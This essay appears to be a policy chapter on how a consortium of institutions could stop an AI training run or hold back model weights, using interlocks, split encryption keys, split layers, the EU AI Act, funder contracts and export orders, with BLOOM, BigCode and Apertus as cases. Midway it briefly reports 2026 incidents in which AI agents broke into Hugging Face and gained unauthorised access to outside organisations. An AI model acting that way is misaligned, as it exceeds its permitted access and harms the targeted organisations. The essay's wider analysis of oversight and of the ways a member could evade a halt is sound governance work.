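The three hosts in the example could build a simple version of CERN's interlock. Each would send the others a permit every few minutes, and the software on all three machines would save a checkpoint and stop if any permit failed to arrive. One host's objection would then halt the whole run. (Whether a single member should have that power is a separate question.)

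Some of the permits could depend on measured limits, as they do at CERN. Software can withdraw a permit within seconds if it detects a sudden rise in the model's error or an attempt to connect to a forbidden network. It is much harder to set a limit for the model's ability to attack a water utility, because a consortium cannot release the model against real utilities to find out which test score predicts a successful attack. CERN's monitors also measure danger indirectly, by detecting secondary particles rather than the heating of a magnet, but engineers have tested how the two are related by deliberately making magnets lose their superconductivity.

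The members could still use their judgement to choose a score in advance. They would probably argue about it, but none of them would know yet whose plans it would disrupt. They could also copy CERN's panel and require specialists to approve any later change, so that a team close to the limit could not raise it alone.

Restarting is even easier for a training run than for the LHC. LHC operators have to replace a dumped beam with a new one, while a stopped training job can resume from its latest checkpoint. A false alarm that staff can resolve in an hour would delay the run by little more than that hour, so the consortium could reasonably set sensitive limits for technical faults. A two-week investigation is far more disruptive, especially if the pause makes the project miss a deadline for using its allocation.

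The beam cannot damage the collider once the carbon block has absorbed it, but after a training run is halted, its checkpoints still contain whatever is dangerous about the model. A useful interlock would therefore also have to block everyone except the evaluators from accessing the checkpoints.

The greatest difference is that the LHC's experiments share one ring, which CERN controls. If CMS withdraws its permit, ATLAS loses its beam too and cannot make its own. Hosts that each held only part of a model would depend on each other in the same way, but in the example each host has a full copy. An administrator who disagreed with a halt could therefore delete the permit check from the local software and resume training alone. The other members would have to rely on the host's promise not to do this, and they might want access to its job records and electricity readings to check.

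## How have open-model projects stopped training or held back weights?

BigScience trained BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion weights, in 2022. According to BigScience's description of its own organisation, Thomas Wolf of the company Hugging Face and two partners from French public computing wanted to build an open collaboration like those at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. More than 1,200 people registered to take part. BigScience's engineers published how they stopped and restarted the training job, and few projects of this kind have done so in as much detail.

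### BigScience's committees

The BLOOM project trained its model on the Jean Zay supercomputer. The project's paper, *BLOOM* (2024), states that the French public body GENCI owned the machine and the national computing centre IDRIS operated it. Hugging Face's *Introducing The World's Largest Open Multilingual Language Model* values the computing grant at about €3 million.

BigScience had two steering committees. The Scientific Steering Committee included all of the roughly 260 people in the founding collaboration, but its advice was not binding. The Public Infrastructure Steering Committee represented those with a stake in the Jean Zay supercomputer, and by a two-thirds vote it could veto the organisers' decisions about how the project used the machine and what data passed through it.

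The veto was hard to use. On a committee of nine, for example, four members could have defeated it. It also applied to decisions, and a job already running does not need a new decision. The committee could perhaps have treated each resubmission of the job as a new decision, but IDRIS's administrators could have stopped the computation much sooner. The committee also had no explicit say over publication. Its power over data might, on a broad reading, have covered copying the weights to another site, but the people who wrote the rule were probably thinking of training data.

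Working groups, which grew in number from 10 to 30, made most of the practical decisions. Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022), in *BigScience*, describe a consensus method in which the groups tried to address the concerns of everyone directly affected, or with relevant expertise, before moving forward. This protects objectors before a run begins, because their concerns delay the launch. During a run, it could have the opposite effect, because training continues during the discussion if the group treats a halt as the change that needs consensus. Live meetings were also difficult with participants on every continent, so evaluators with a result like the one on day 20 would have needed a faster process.

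### The file that stopped the job

In practice, a small team controlled the run. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* credits more than half a dozen of the company's full-time employees with running the training from start to finish, while the team that managed Jean Zay provided system administration. Hugging Face also operates the website where BigScience posted the weights. Its staff could therefore stop the computation and take down the official download, although the project had over a thousand participants.

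*Fault Tolerance*, a guide by an engineer who worked on BLOOM, explains that the engineers could not easily stop a job if the colleague who had started it was asleep, because they had no administrator rights. They added a "kill switch" to the training program. Before each iteration, the program checked for a particular file and, if it was there, saved a checkpoint and exited. A colleague could then fix the problem and restart the job.

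BLOOM trained on 366 billion tokens over 117 days, processing about 4.2 million tokens per iteration. The run therefore had about 87,000 iterations, which took just under two minutes each on average. Saving a checkpoint took 40 seconds, so the switch could stop the run within about three minutes without losing any work.

The engineers queued several jobs at a time so that the next would start as soon as one finished or crashed. Stopping one job would only have started another, so each new job also checked for the file when it started and quit immediately if it found it.

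This would help the evaluators in the example more than Slurm's own permissions do, because they would need only the right to create a file in one project folder at each host, not the powers of an account manager. But a file on one machine would stop only that machine's copy of the model, and anyone who could delete the file could restart the training. The BLOOM team also ran a program that checked about once an hour and emailed them if no job was running or waiting. With a similar alert, the rest of a consortium would quickly learn that training had stopped, but not why, so whoever creates the file could write their name and reason in it.

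*Fault Tolerance* describes a related "save switch", which makes the program save an extra checkpoint and keep running. It is mainly meant to capture the model when its error behaves strangely, but evaluators could also use it to get a snapshot to test without interrupting anyone's work.

### What interrupted BLOOM, and what ended it

Most interruptions to BLOOM's training were routine. One or two GPUs failed each week, and spare machines automatically replaced them. The team saved checkpoints every three hours, so little work was lost when a GPU failed. A software bug and shortages of disk space caused longer stops of 5 to 10 hours. The model's error jumped once but soon fell again.

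The BigScience team had collected about 341 billion tokens of text and planned to train on that amount. After other researchers published new findings during the run on how much data large models need, the team added 25 billion tokens by repeating some of the text. This took about eight days at the run's average speed. The training settings allowed for up to 410 billion tokens if there was enough computing time, but the run ended at 366 billion on 6 July 2022.

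The BLOOM team extended the run to get a better model, and could in principle have shortened it just as easily for safety. But its schedule discouraged delay. Akiki and colleagues recall that the machine's limited availability forced the groups to do work in parallel that they would have preferred to do in sequence. The training program also froze unless the engineers switched on a setting meant for debugging. They tried several times to find the cause but never did, and because they could not wait any longer, they trained the whole model with the setting on.

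This was a sensible way to handle a harmless bug, but it would be a bad way to handle an alarming result in a safety test, because a team in a hurry might settle for a workaround that makes the result disappear.

Before BLOOM, BigScience engineers spent several months trying to train a model with 104 billion weights, but gave up because its error kept growing out of control. When they went back to an earlier checkpoint, the run usually failed again later. They suspected the number format, which cannot represent values above about 65,000, and used one with a much wider range for BLOOM. Similarly, if a consortium returns to a checkpoint from before a dangerous ability appeared and resumes with the same data and methods, the model will probably acquire the ability again.

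### BigCode and Apertus

BigCode, a project to build models that write computer code, had a simpler structure. Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow led it jointly. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) reports that it had 675 participants by May 2023. If participants could not agree, the leader of the relevant working group tried to settle the question. As a last resort, a steering committee with one leader from each company could break the tie, but BigCode's published rules do not specify who would break a tie between the companies.

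If ServiceNow and Hugging Face had disagreed about halting a BigCode run, the company whose computers were in use would have had the advantage. BigCode trained its first model, SantaCoder, on ServiceNow's computers. It announced that it would use them for the much larger StarCoder too, but eventually trained StarCoder on a Hugging Face cluster with 512 GPUs. The main run used about 320,000 GPU-hours, or 26 days on the full cluster. After the switch, Hugging Face could stop the training most easily because it could give the order to its own staff, though ServiceNow could still argue for a halt in the committee.

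Apertus was a joint project of two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). *Apertus* lists three project leads, two from EPFL and one from ETH Zurich. EPFL's announcement of Apertus says that one of them, Martin Jaggi, sits on the steering committee of the Swiss AI Initiative, the wider programme behind the model. Neither title shows who had the authority to halt training or delay the release.

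CSCS gave the project its own section of the supercomputer, where the machine-learning engineers could change the software without waiting for the staff who ran the rest of the system. Each training job submitted its own successor once it had started properly, so anyone stopping the run would have had to cancel the waiting job first.

The Apertus team went back to earlier checkpoints at least twice. In one case, the model's error was computed as an invalid number, probably because of faulty hardware. In the other, the engineers were trying a more compact number format that made training about 26 per cent faster. After about 300 billion tokens, or 2 per cent of the planned total, the error rose sharply, so they rolled back and returned to the old format.

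Engineers can make such decisions without a vote because everyone involved wants the error to fall and can see it on the same chart. The chart would do little to reveal the danger in the example, because the error may fall steadily while a model learns to break into a water utility.

### No halt on safety grounds

None of these accounts describes a project halting a run because the model seemed dangerous. This is weak evidence about what an open project would do if a model did seem dangerous, since these models were unlikely to cause such alarm. Neither BLOOM nor BigCode was trying to reach abilities that no earlier model had. BLOOM's design closely followed GPT-3, which OpenAI had described in 2020, and BigCode aimed to match a code model that OpenAI already offered as a service.

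The Apertus team considered whether safety problems should delay the release of its models. Testers manually checked the models for several kinds of harm, including help with weapons of mass destruction, medical disinformation and propaganda in less common languages. They found room for improvement but nothing they thought warranted a delay. Because they tested the finished chat models, their results could inform the decision to release but came too late to stop the training. To be able to halt a run on safety grounds, a consortium has to test checkpoints during the run.

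### One copy is enough

Training BLOOM took almost four months on 384 GPUs, but anyone with a copy of the weights could release them. The weights took up 329 gigabytes, compared with 2.3 terabytes for a full checkpoint, so one person with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could upload them in about 45 minutes.

This makes withholding weights much harder than halting a run. If two of the three hosts in the example stop, training slows to a third of its speed, but if one of the seven members publishes the model, the public gets all of it even when the other six withhold it. The decision then belongs to whichever member is most confident that the model is safe, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

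Weights can leak even if no member wants to publish them. Suppose seven institutions each hold a copy, and each independently has a 2 per cent chance per year of losing control of it. The chance that at least one copy leaks in a year is 1 − 0.98⁷, or about 13 per cent. With three copies, it is about 6 per cent. The risk also depends on how many people at each institution can read the files, so a consortium could reduce it by giving most of its researchers access to the model through a server instead of sending them the weights.

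While its model was still training, BigScience (2022) posted a notice directing readers to intermediate checkpoints on Hugging Face's website. These let outsiders study how the model developed, which was one of the project's aims. But if someone had discovered a serious danger late in training, halting the run would have withheld from the public only what the model had learned since the last published checkpoint.

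### Embargoes, gates and licences

A consortium can hold back a model for a time, choose who receives it or attach conditions to its use. It can also keep the full weights at one site. These methods differ in what they allow the consortium to reverse later:

| Method | What the consortium can still undo | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| Embargo | The plan to publish, until the embargo ends | A leak during the embargo |
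| Gated download | Access for new users | Copies that approved users already have |
| Use-restricting licence | A user's legal permission, if they break the terms | The practical ability to run the model |
| Full weights at one site | Other members' access through that site | Copying or theft at the site itself |

The most important detail of an embargo is what happens when the members cannot agree. A deadlock leads to release if the weights become public on a fixed date unless the members vote otherwise, but it keeps the model private if the embargo lasts until they vote to end it. A member that expects to have doubts would prefer the second rule, but a funder that paid for an open model might not.

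BigCode set different access rules for different parts of its data. Anyone could download The Stack, its 6.4-terabyte collection of source code, after accepting the terms of use, and users had done so 50,200 times by May 2023. Researchers had to apply for access to 12,000 code samples in which workers had marked names, passwords and other private information, and the project's maintainers decided each case. The project's stewards kept the raw 102-terabyte collection.

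For a potentially dangerous model, only the stricter gate would offer much protection. It also requires someone to read the applications, verify applicants' identities, and refuse some of them. In a federated consortium, the members would have to agree on who does this, because an applicant whom one member refused could otherwise try another.

BigCode also tried to make its dataset, The Stack, recallable. Programmers could ask the project to remove their code, and 44 had done so by the time the team prepared StarCoder's training data. Anyone who downloaded The Stack agreed to replace old copies with the latest usable version and to impose the same terms on anyone they shared it with. A consortium could write a similar clause that requires users to delete a withdrawn model. Responsible users would probably comply, but the consortium could not check thousands of private disks. Recall is harder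 still once a model has learned from the data, because removing specific information from trained weights is an unsolved technical problem, according to Hughes and colleagues.

BLOOM's licence lets anyone use the model free of charge if they accept 13 restrictions on its use. The restrictions also cover models made by training BLOOM further or by distillation, which means training another model to imitate BLOOM's outputs. BigScience released the source code under a separate licence without these restrictions. BigCode's licence for StarCoder has a similar structure and requires anyone who shares the model, or a modified version, to pass on the same or similar restrictions and include documentation at least as good as the original.

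GENCI describes BLOOM's licence as limiting potentially dangerous uses. The licence may well discourage a company that has lawyers and a reputation to protect, and it gives the licensor grounds to complain to a website that hosts an offending copy. But someone who plans to attack a water utility is unlikely to worry about breaching a software licence.

The Apertus team chose Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that, according to CSCS (2026), allows both research and commercial use. It also published its training code, intermediate checkpoints and data-preparation scripts. These releases make the model easier to audit and reuse, but leave the developers with even less influence over what users do.

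Keeping the full weights at one site offers the most control, at least if the run takes place there. When three hosts train full copies, as in the example, one can become the sole custodian only if the other two delete theirs. A single custodian can refuse access to members that paid for the model, or lose the weights in a fire. A backup at another institution protects against fire but creates a second copy that someone could release. Encrypting the backup solves this if no single institution has the key.

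### A key in several parts

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. The members could encrypt the weights and divide the key so that any k of the n members can reconstruct it, but a group smaller than k learns nothing about the key. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard way to do this in 1979.

In Shamir's method, the secret is the point where a curve crosses the vertical axis, and each member receives another point on the curve. If any two members should be able to recover the secret, the curve is a straight line, because two points determine a line but one does not. For any three members it is a parabola, and so on. In general, the software chooses random numbers a₁ to aₖ₋₁ and calculates

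f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹ (mod p),

where s is the secret and p is a prime number larger than s and n. "Mod p" means that only the remainder after division by p counts. The first member receives f(1), the second f(2), and so on.

Suppose the secret is 5, p is 11 and any two of three members should be able to recover it. The software picks the random number 4, which gives the line f(x) = 5 + 4x. The members' shares are 9, 2 and 6, since 13 and 17 leave remainders of 2 and 6 when divided by 11. The first and third members can work out that the line rises by 4 at each step and count back from 9 to the secret, 5. The first member alone knows only that f(1) = 9. Each possible secret from 0 to 10 fits exactly one line through that point, so the first member can't tell which is right.

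A real key is much longer, but each share is still about as long as the key, and the calculation takes a fraction of a second. Encrypting the model takes the most time. At one gigabyte per second, it would take a little over two minutes for Apertus's weights and about five and a half for BLOOM's.

With seven members and k = 4, no group of three could unlock the model, and any four could keep it locked by refusing to take part. In general, n − k + 1 refusals are enough to keep it locked. Losing that many shares would make the model permanently unreadable, so members would need to store them carefully.

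Four members could also deliberately destroy their shares, which would make every encrypted copy of the model useless, including forgotten backups. This would delete the model much more thoroughly than searching disks at seven institutions. But no member could prove that it had not secretly kept its share, and any copies already decrypted would be unaffected.

A split key is much less helpful during training because the processors need the unencrypted weights. The training software could encrypt each checkpoint immediately after saving it, but restarting after a crash would then require k members to combine their shares. BLOOM's team would have had to do this once or twice a week if switching to spare machines required reloading a checkpoint. The Apertus team planned for a failure every few hours, so its members would have been on call day and night.

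A practical compromise would be to leave only the latest checkpoints unencrypted. *Fault Tolerance* recommends keeping the two most recent ones readily available in case the last is damaged. The host would then always have a usable copy of the model during the run, and an administrator there could take it without anyone's key share. A split key would protect only older checkpoints, backups and the finished model.

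Unlocking the model creates a similar weakness, because whoever combines the shares has the whole key and whoever decrypts the file has the whole model. Even after one legitimate use, such as repeating the water-utility test, the members have to trust the person who ran the test to delete the decrypted copy. Some processors can run programs in protected memory that even the machine's operator should not be able to read. With these processors, the members would have to trust fewer people, but they would depend on the manufacturer's design, and researchers have repeatedly found flaws in such protections.

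### A model in several parts

Splitting a model's layers among the hosts gives each host a veto over training and also keeps any one institution from having all of the weights. BLOOM's engineers split their model among the GPUs of one supercomputer, both by groups of layers and by dividing individual layers among neighbouring GPUs. Hugging Face explains that dividing individual layers requires very fast connections and advises against it even between most machines in the same room, so separate institutions would need to split the model by groups of layers.

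Running a finished model with its layers split across sites is fairly practical. Apertus's larger model represents each token as 8,192 numbers between layers. At two bytes per number, one site would send the next only about 16 kilobytes per token. Delay would be a bigger problem than the amount of data. If three sites each held a third of the layers and every transfer took 10 milliseconds, each new token would spend 30 milliseconds in transit. One conversation could then produce at most about 33 tokens per second, which is still faster than most people read. Any site could end all use of the model by disconnecting.

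Training is far more demanding because sites must process millions of tokens at once. Apertus used 16.8 million tokens per iteration, so each site would have to send the next about 275 gigabytes of results and receive a similar amount of corrections back. At the run's normal speed, an iteration took less than six seconds, so keeping up would require a connection of about 390 gigabits per second in each direction. Two GPUs in the Swiss supercomputer together have that much network capacity, but a connection that fast between cities would be a major expense for a single project. Compressing the results can greatly reduce the traffic, and the Agora system trained a much smaller split model over ordinary internet connections.

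Sites also wait for one another. If a batch passed through three sites in one piece, only one site would be working at any moment. Engineers reduce the waiting by cutting the batch into chunks, so the first site can start on the second chunk while the next site processes the first chunk. With p sites that work at equal speed and m chunks, each site is idle for a fraction (p − 1)/(m + p − 1) of the time. For three sites, this is 20 per cent with 8 chunks and about 6 per cent with 32.

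Cryptographers have also developed ways to compute with weights that stay hidden from everyone involved. These methods protect the weights better than splitting the layers does, but they need so much extra computation and communication that they are poorly suited to training large models.

A model has to be split from the start of training. If the three hosts in the example divided theirs on day 20, each would already have a full copy and could keep it. Even with a split from day one, two hosts could combine their parts and lack only a third of the layers. They could train replacements, probably at a much lower cost than training a new model, because the layers they already had would guide the training. A single host could attempt the same thing with more effort. It could also train an imitation of its partners' layers using the results that normally pass through its own part of the model.

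Openness makes such a reconstruction easier. The Apertus team's main run used about 6 million GPU-hours, and the team's published code and data scripts would spare a defecting member most of the work of designing a replacement run. A consortium that wanted a split to provide lasting protection might therefore also have to withhold some of its training methods and data, which could defeat the purpose of an open project.

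## What can regulators and funders order a consortium to do?

The members of a consortium can agree to halt a run or block access to the weights. A regulator or funder can act without their agreement, but it needs someone to receive its orders, and a consortium is often only a contract between institutions, with no staff of its own.

The EU's AI Act puts its duties for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, on the "provider". A provider is a person or body that develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, even free of charge.

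### Who counts as the provider

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), if several organisations develop a model for a consortium, which then places it on the market, "usually the coordinator of the collaborative or the consortium is the provider". The consortium itself may be the provider instead, and the Commission decides case by case. artificialintelligenceact.eu's summary, *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), adds that the answer depends on "the facts and contractual arrangements", but the Commission's text does not mention contracts. The seven members in the example could offer their agreement as evidence of who does what, but they could not count on it to transfer legal duties between them.

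The coordinator in the example would therefore probably be the provider, whether or not it hosts one of the machines. The three hosts would probably not be providers merely because the model trains on their equipment. Similarly, when a developer uploads a model to a website that stores models, the Commission considers the developer, not the website, to be the model's provider. But a host that published the weights under its own name, against the others' wishes, might become a provider.

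The result might be much the same if the Commission treated the consortium itself as the provider. The European Commission's *Article 92*, which sets out the Act's rules on evaluating models, requires the people authorised to represent a provider without legal personality to give officials the access they request. In most consortia, the coordinator represents the members to outside bodies.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so it is €15 million for any provider with a turnover below €500 million. A university that agreed to coordinate a project because of its administrative skills could be liable for a large fine over machines it has no right to access.

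### Which powers reach a run in progress

The Act's strictest rules for models concern "systemic risk", its term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. The Commission enforces them through its AI Office. The providers' duties took effect a year before the Commission's powers to enforce them:

| Duty or power | Article | In effect since | Does it apply during training? |
|---|---|---|---|
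| Provider notifies the Commission of a model with systemic risk | 52(1) | 2 August 2025 | Yes, within two weeks of learning that the model will meet the threshold |
| Provider assesses and reduces systemic risk | 55(1) | 2 August 2025 | Yes, in the Commission's view |
| Commission requests information | 91 | 2 August 2026 | Yes, in the Commission's view |
| Commission evaluates the model | 92 | 2 August 2026 | Yes, in the Commission's view |
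| Commission requests measures to reduce the risk | 93(1)(b) | 2 August 2026 | Perhaps, after an evaluation |
| Commission requests that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model | 93(1)(c) | 2 August 2026 | Perhaps, to prevent a first release; withdrawal and recall only apply afterwards |

Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. BLOOM, released in 2022, is probably one of these models, but BigScience finished its work years ago, and it is unclear which of its former partners would be responsible for the model now.

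The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, or individual calculations. A common estimate of the total is

C = 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The factor of 6 arises because each token takes about two operations per weight to process and four more to work out the corrections. For Apertus, with 70 billion weights and about 15 trillion tokens, the total is 6.3 × 10²⁴, or 63 per cent of the threshold. A consortium that trained a model of this size would have the ordinary duties of a provider, which begin at around 10²³ operations, but would not automatically have the stricter ones.

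Suppose the example's run were about twice as large, at 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Each host would perform only 4 × 10²⁴, well below the threshold, but the Commission counts all the computation behind weights that a developer combines by averaging or merging, so someone has to add up the three hosts' figures. The run would not cross the threshold until day 50, but the coordinator would have to notify the Commission before then. Developers plan their computing in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main run begins and to notify it within two weeks if the estimate exceeds the threshold.

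A consortium can also cross the threshold by extending a planned run. The BLOOM team extended its run by about 7 per cent, and the same extension would take a run planned at 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations just above 10²⁵. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 per cent, so a provider could honestly report 8 × 10²⁴ and still be over the threshold.

The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The water-utility test might prompt such an alert. But the Act's standard is abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that standard to rise over time. If the leading commercial models could already break into water utilities, a university model that learned to do so might be dangerous without meeting the standard.

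### Does the Act apply before release?

The Commission considers a model's life to begin when its main training run starts, and expects providers to manage systemic risk from then on. A consortium could dispute this because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. *Recital 25* in the preamble, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, likewise states that the rules should not apply to product-oriented research and testing before release.

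One way to reconcile the two is to say that a developer who intends to release a model must manage its risks during training, and is accountable for that work once the model is on the market. On a narrower reading, a consortium that never releases its model never becomes a provider, so the duties never apply to it. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question.

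In 2026, the EU AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Legal experts disagreed about whether the AI Act covered the incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

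Under the narrower reading, a cautious decision by the seven members on day 20 never to release the model would also weaken the Commission's claim to supervise what they did with it. They could continue training it for their own research, with three full copies on disk, and argue that the Act did not apply.

A model can also reach the market without a public release. The Commission's examples include copying a model onto a customer's computers and using a model internally for work essential to a service for other people. Passing a checkpoint between members that are developing the model together probably doesn't count as either. But a member company that used the day-20 checkpoint to serve its own customers could bring the model under the Act before the other members had discussed releasing it.

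### What the Commission could do after day 20

The European Commission has no express power to stop a training run. Under *Article 93* (European Commission), it may ask a provider to comply with certain duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall its model. In September 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could request a recall "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would do little about weights that others had already downloaded, and it would not affect a training run still in progress.

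The best legal argument for a halt is that pausing training is a way to reduce systemic risk. The Commission would first need an evaluation that raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Before starting an evaluation, the AI Office must consult a board of representatives from the member states. To get access to the model, it must send a request that gives its reasons and sets a deadline, and it may hold talks with the provider beforehand. These steps would be hard to finish in the 40 days left in the example.

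The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, 22 days after it gained the power to do so (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). If it took as long to respond to the water-utility test, its first letter would arrive on day 42 and would be a request for information, not an order to halt. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small and cites a recommendation that the EU expand this supervision to at least 160 staff by 2030.

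An informal conversation could have more effect. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with providers as the AI Office's first choice, and the AI Office encourages developers to stay in contact during training. A public university that depends on EU grants might well pause its run if Commission officials called with concerns. The call would give the university no new authority over the hosts, but it would be a strong argument at the members' meeting.

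*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed rules for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in recruitment or medical devices, to December 2027 and August 2028, but left the Commission's powers over models unchanged.

The amendment also lets the AI Office enter business premises, copy records and seal rooms during an inspection. These powers cover certain AI systems, such as a chatbot that a company builds on its own model, but not a model still in training. If the consortium already ran a chatbot based on an earlier model, inspectors could visit its offices to investigate the chatbot. They might learn about the new training run during the visit, but the inspection would not entitle them to stop it.

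### Where the exclusions end

Article 2(6) of the Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes models created and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A consortium could rely on this exclusion if it trained a model to study how language models learn and used it for nothing else, but not if it also planned to offer the model to hospitals and businesses, even if every member were a university. Apertus would have difficulty qualifying because its licence allows commercial use.

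A model released free of charge can still fall under the Act, since the Commission lists uploading a model to a public repository as an example of placing it on the market. But the supply must take place "in the course of a commercial activity", and a university might argue that publishing research for free is not commercial. That argument would be stronger for a small experimental model than for one the university's partners had advertised to industry.

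Providers of open-source models have fewer duties. They do not have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, and providers outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative inside it. They must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption ends if the model poses systemic risk.

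To qualify for the exemption, a provider must publish the weights and allow everyone to use, change and share the model without payment. A research-only licence would not qualify. A provider may verify users' identities for security, and its licence may include proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger the public. BLOOM's 13 restrictions might meet this standard, but the Commission would have to examine each one. A consortium could therefore check users' identities before allowing downloads and keep the exemption, but an evaluator worried about the model might want more control over who receives it.

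### Duties without command

If the Act applies, the coordinator of a model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. In the example, that infrastructure is three supercomputers, each under different management. If a thief copied a checkpoint from one of them, the coordinator would have to report the theft, but might learn of it only if the host chose to disclose it.

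The Act does not excuse a provider because its partners refused to cooperate. The Commission could perhaps consider a coordinator's honest attempts to halt the run when setting a fine, but the coordinator would be unwise to count on that. Before it accepts the role, the coordinator needs enforceable promises from the hosts to supply information and carry out a halt.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document that helps providers show that they comply with the Act. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories should decide who oversees systemic risk, who manages it, who supports and monitors that work, and who checks it independently. These people must have enough staff, money, information and computing power to do their jobs.

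A company can meet this commitment by reorganising internally. In a consortium, the members' assembly could oversee the risk and the coordinator could manage it, but the hosts would still own the computing power. If a host could refuse to provide the processors needed to repeat the water-utility test, the coordinator would be responsible for managing the risk without having the means to do so.

Signatories also promise to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and they must always consider attacks on computer systems among those risks. This promise is more useful to the evaluators than anything in Article 93, because it covers development as well as release. But each signatory judges its own model. A coordinator that had signed the Code could find the risk unacceptable on day 20 and ask for a halt, while hosts that had signed nothing continued the run.

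Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code. A provider that has not signed must show another way that it complies, and can expect more questions from the AI Office. The July 2026 amendment removed the Commission's option to give the Code general validity throughout the EU, so a consortium can still choose whether to sign.

### What a funder can stop

A funder's power comes from a contract, so it applies whether or not the model reaches the market. The EU's model grant agreement, the standard contract for research programmes such as Horizon Europe, lets the funder suspend payments, suspend the grant or end it. The funder can also end the participation of a single beneficiary, the contract's term for an institution that receives the grant.

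Before taking any of these steps, the funder must normally send a letter with its reasons and allow 30 days for a reply. If it then confirms its decision, a suspension takes effect the next day. Suppose that the funder heard about the water-utility test at once and wrote on day 21. Unless the coordinator replied early, the reply period would end on day 51 and the suspension could begin on day 52, eight days before the end of the run. (The funder can delay a payment without this notice if, for example, it needs to check a claim, but that only postpones the money.)

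The funder would also need grounds, which include fraud, serious breach of the agreement and, where the grant has such rules, breach of ethics or security requirements. A dangerous test result is none of these if the researchers have followed the rules. A funder that wanted to be able to respond to such a result would have to write that power into the grant conditions, perhaps by requiring tests at fixed points and a pause if the model fails one.

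None of these measures stops a job that is already running. During a suspension, the consortium cannot charge its costs to the grant, but the salaries and electricity bills for the last week of training are small compared with what the members have already spent. EuroHPC may have allocated the computing time under a separate decision, in which case suspending the grant does not cancel the allocation. A host that wanted the finished model could pay its own costs for eight days.

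Removing a beneficiary could make matters worse, because a host that lost its grant would still have its supercomputer and a copy of the weights but less reason to listen to its former partners. The coordinator can ask the funder, on behalf of the other members, to remove a beneficiary, but this process is for deciding who takes part in the rest of a project and is far too slow for an emergency.

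The standard agreement also gives members some reason to continue a run. They are jointly responsible for the technical work, and if one fails to do its part, the others must arrange for somebody else to do it. If a host halted its share of the run over safety, the remaining members might feel obliged to find a replacement machine. Members must also promptly tell the funder about events likely to affect or delay the project. They could count a two-week pause as such an event but might not count an alarming test result that nobody acted on, so the funder could hear about a consortium that paused sooner than one that ignored a warning.

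A funder has much more influence before it pays out the money and when the members next apply for funding. Few universities would ignore a programme officer who asked them to wait two weeks, even if the officer could not require them to.

### When one government gives an order

A national government can act faster than a funder, but usually only against people and property within its reach. In June 2026, an American export-control order barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could comply because it controlled its own servers and could withdraw both models from everyone, whereas a consortium has no central control of this kind.

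Suppose one of the three hosts in the example were American and received a similar order on day 20. It would have to stop sending weights to its partners. It might also have to lock out foreign researchers at its own site, because American export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as exporting it. Its copy of the model would drop out of the joint run, but the other two hosts could continue more slowly.

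The order would not necessarily halt training on the American copy either. It would restrict who could access the model, but the host could continue training with American staff. One government's attempt to contain a model could therefore result in two models developing separately, with fewer people able to compare them. The evaluators might lose access to the American copy when they most needed to test it.

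American law can also apply to American technology abroad, and most large AI supercomputers contain chips designed by American companies. The American government could therefore pressure the other hosts by threatening to restrict their future chip supplies. But a host with working machines could finish the remaining 40 days of training without buying more chips.

The coordinator could receive conflicting orders. If it were American and the model were due for release in Europe, the AI Office might ask for access to evaluate the model while the US government forbade the coordinator to show it to foreigners, including European officials. The coordinator would then need either the US government's permission to share the model or the AI Office's agreement to wait. Hosts in Europe could give the AI Office access to their copies instead, but only if they were willing.

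### Proposals for a stop that governments operate

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments control computing power directly through a "Compute Pause Button", which would combine limits built into chips, licences that chips need in order to run, a worldwide register of chips, and controls on their production and export. Governments could then block a large run without its owners' consent. The paper acknowledges that some of the hardware is not ready, that the necessary political agreement does not exist, and that any fixed limit becomes outdated as developers learn to train capable models with less computation. It proposes that experts revise the limit regularly. A limit on computation is also a crude measure of danger. A ceiling of 10²⁵ operations would let a run the size of Apertus continue whatever its evaluators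 found, but would stop a larger, harmless one. States would find it hard to agree on who should control the button, since whoever did could use it against a rival country's research.

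## How many members should it take to stop a run, and to restart it?

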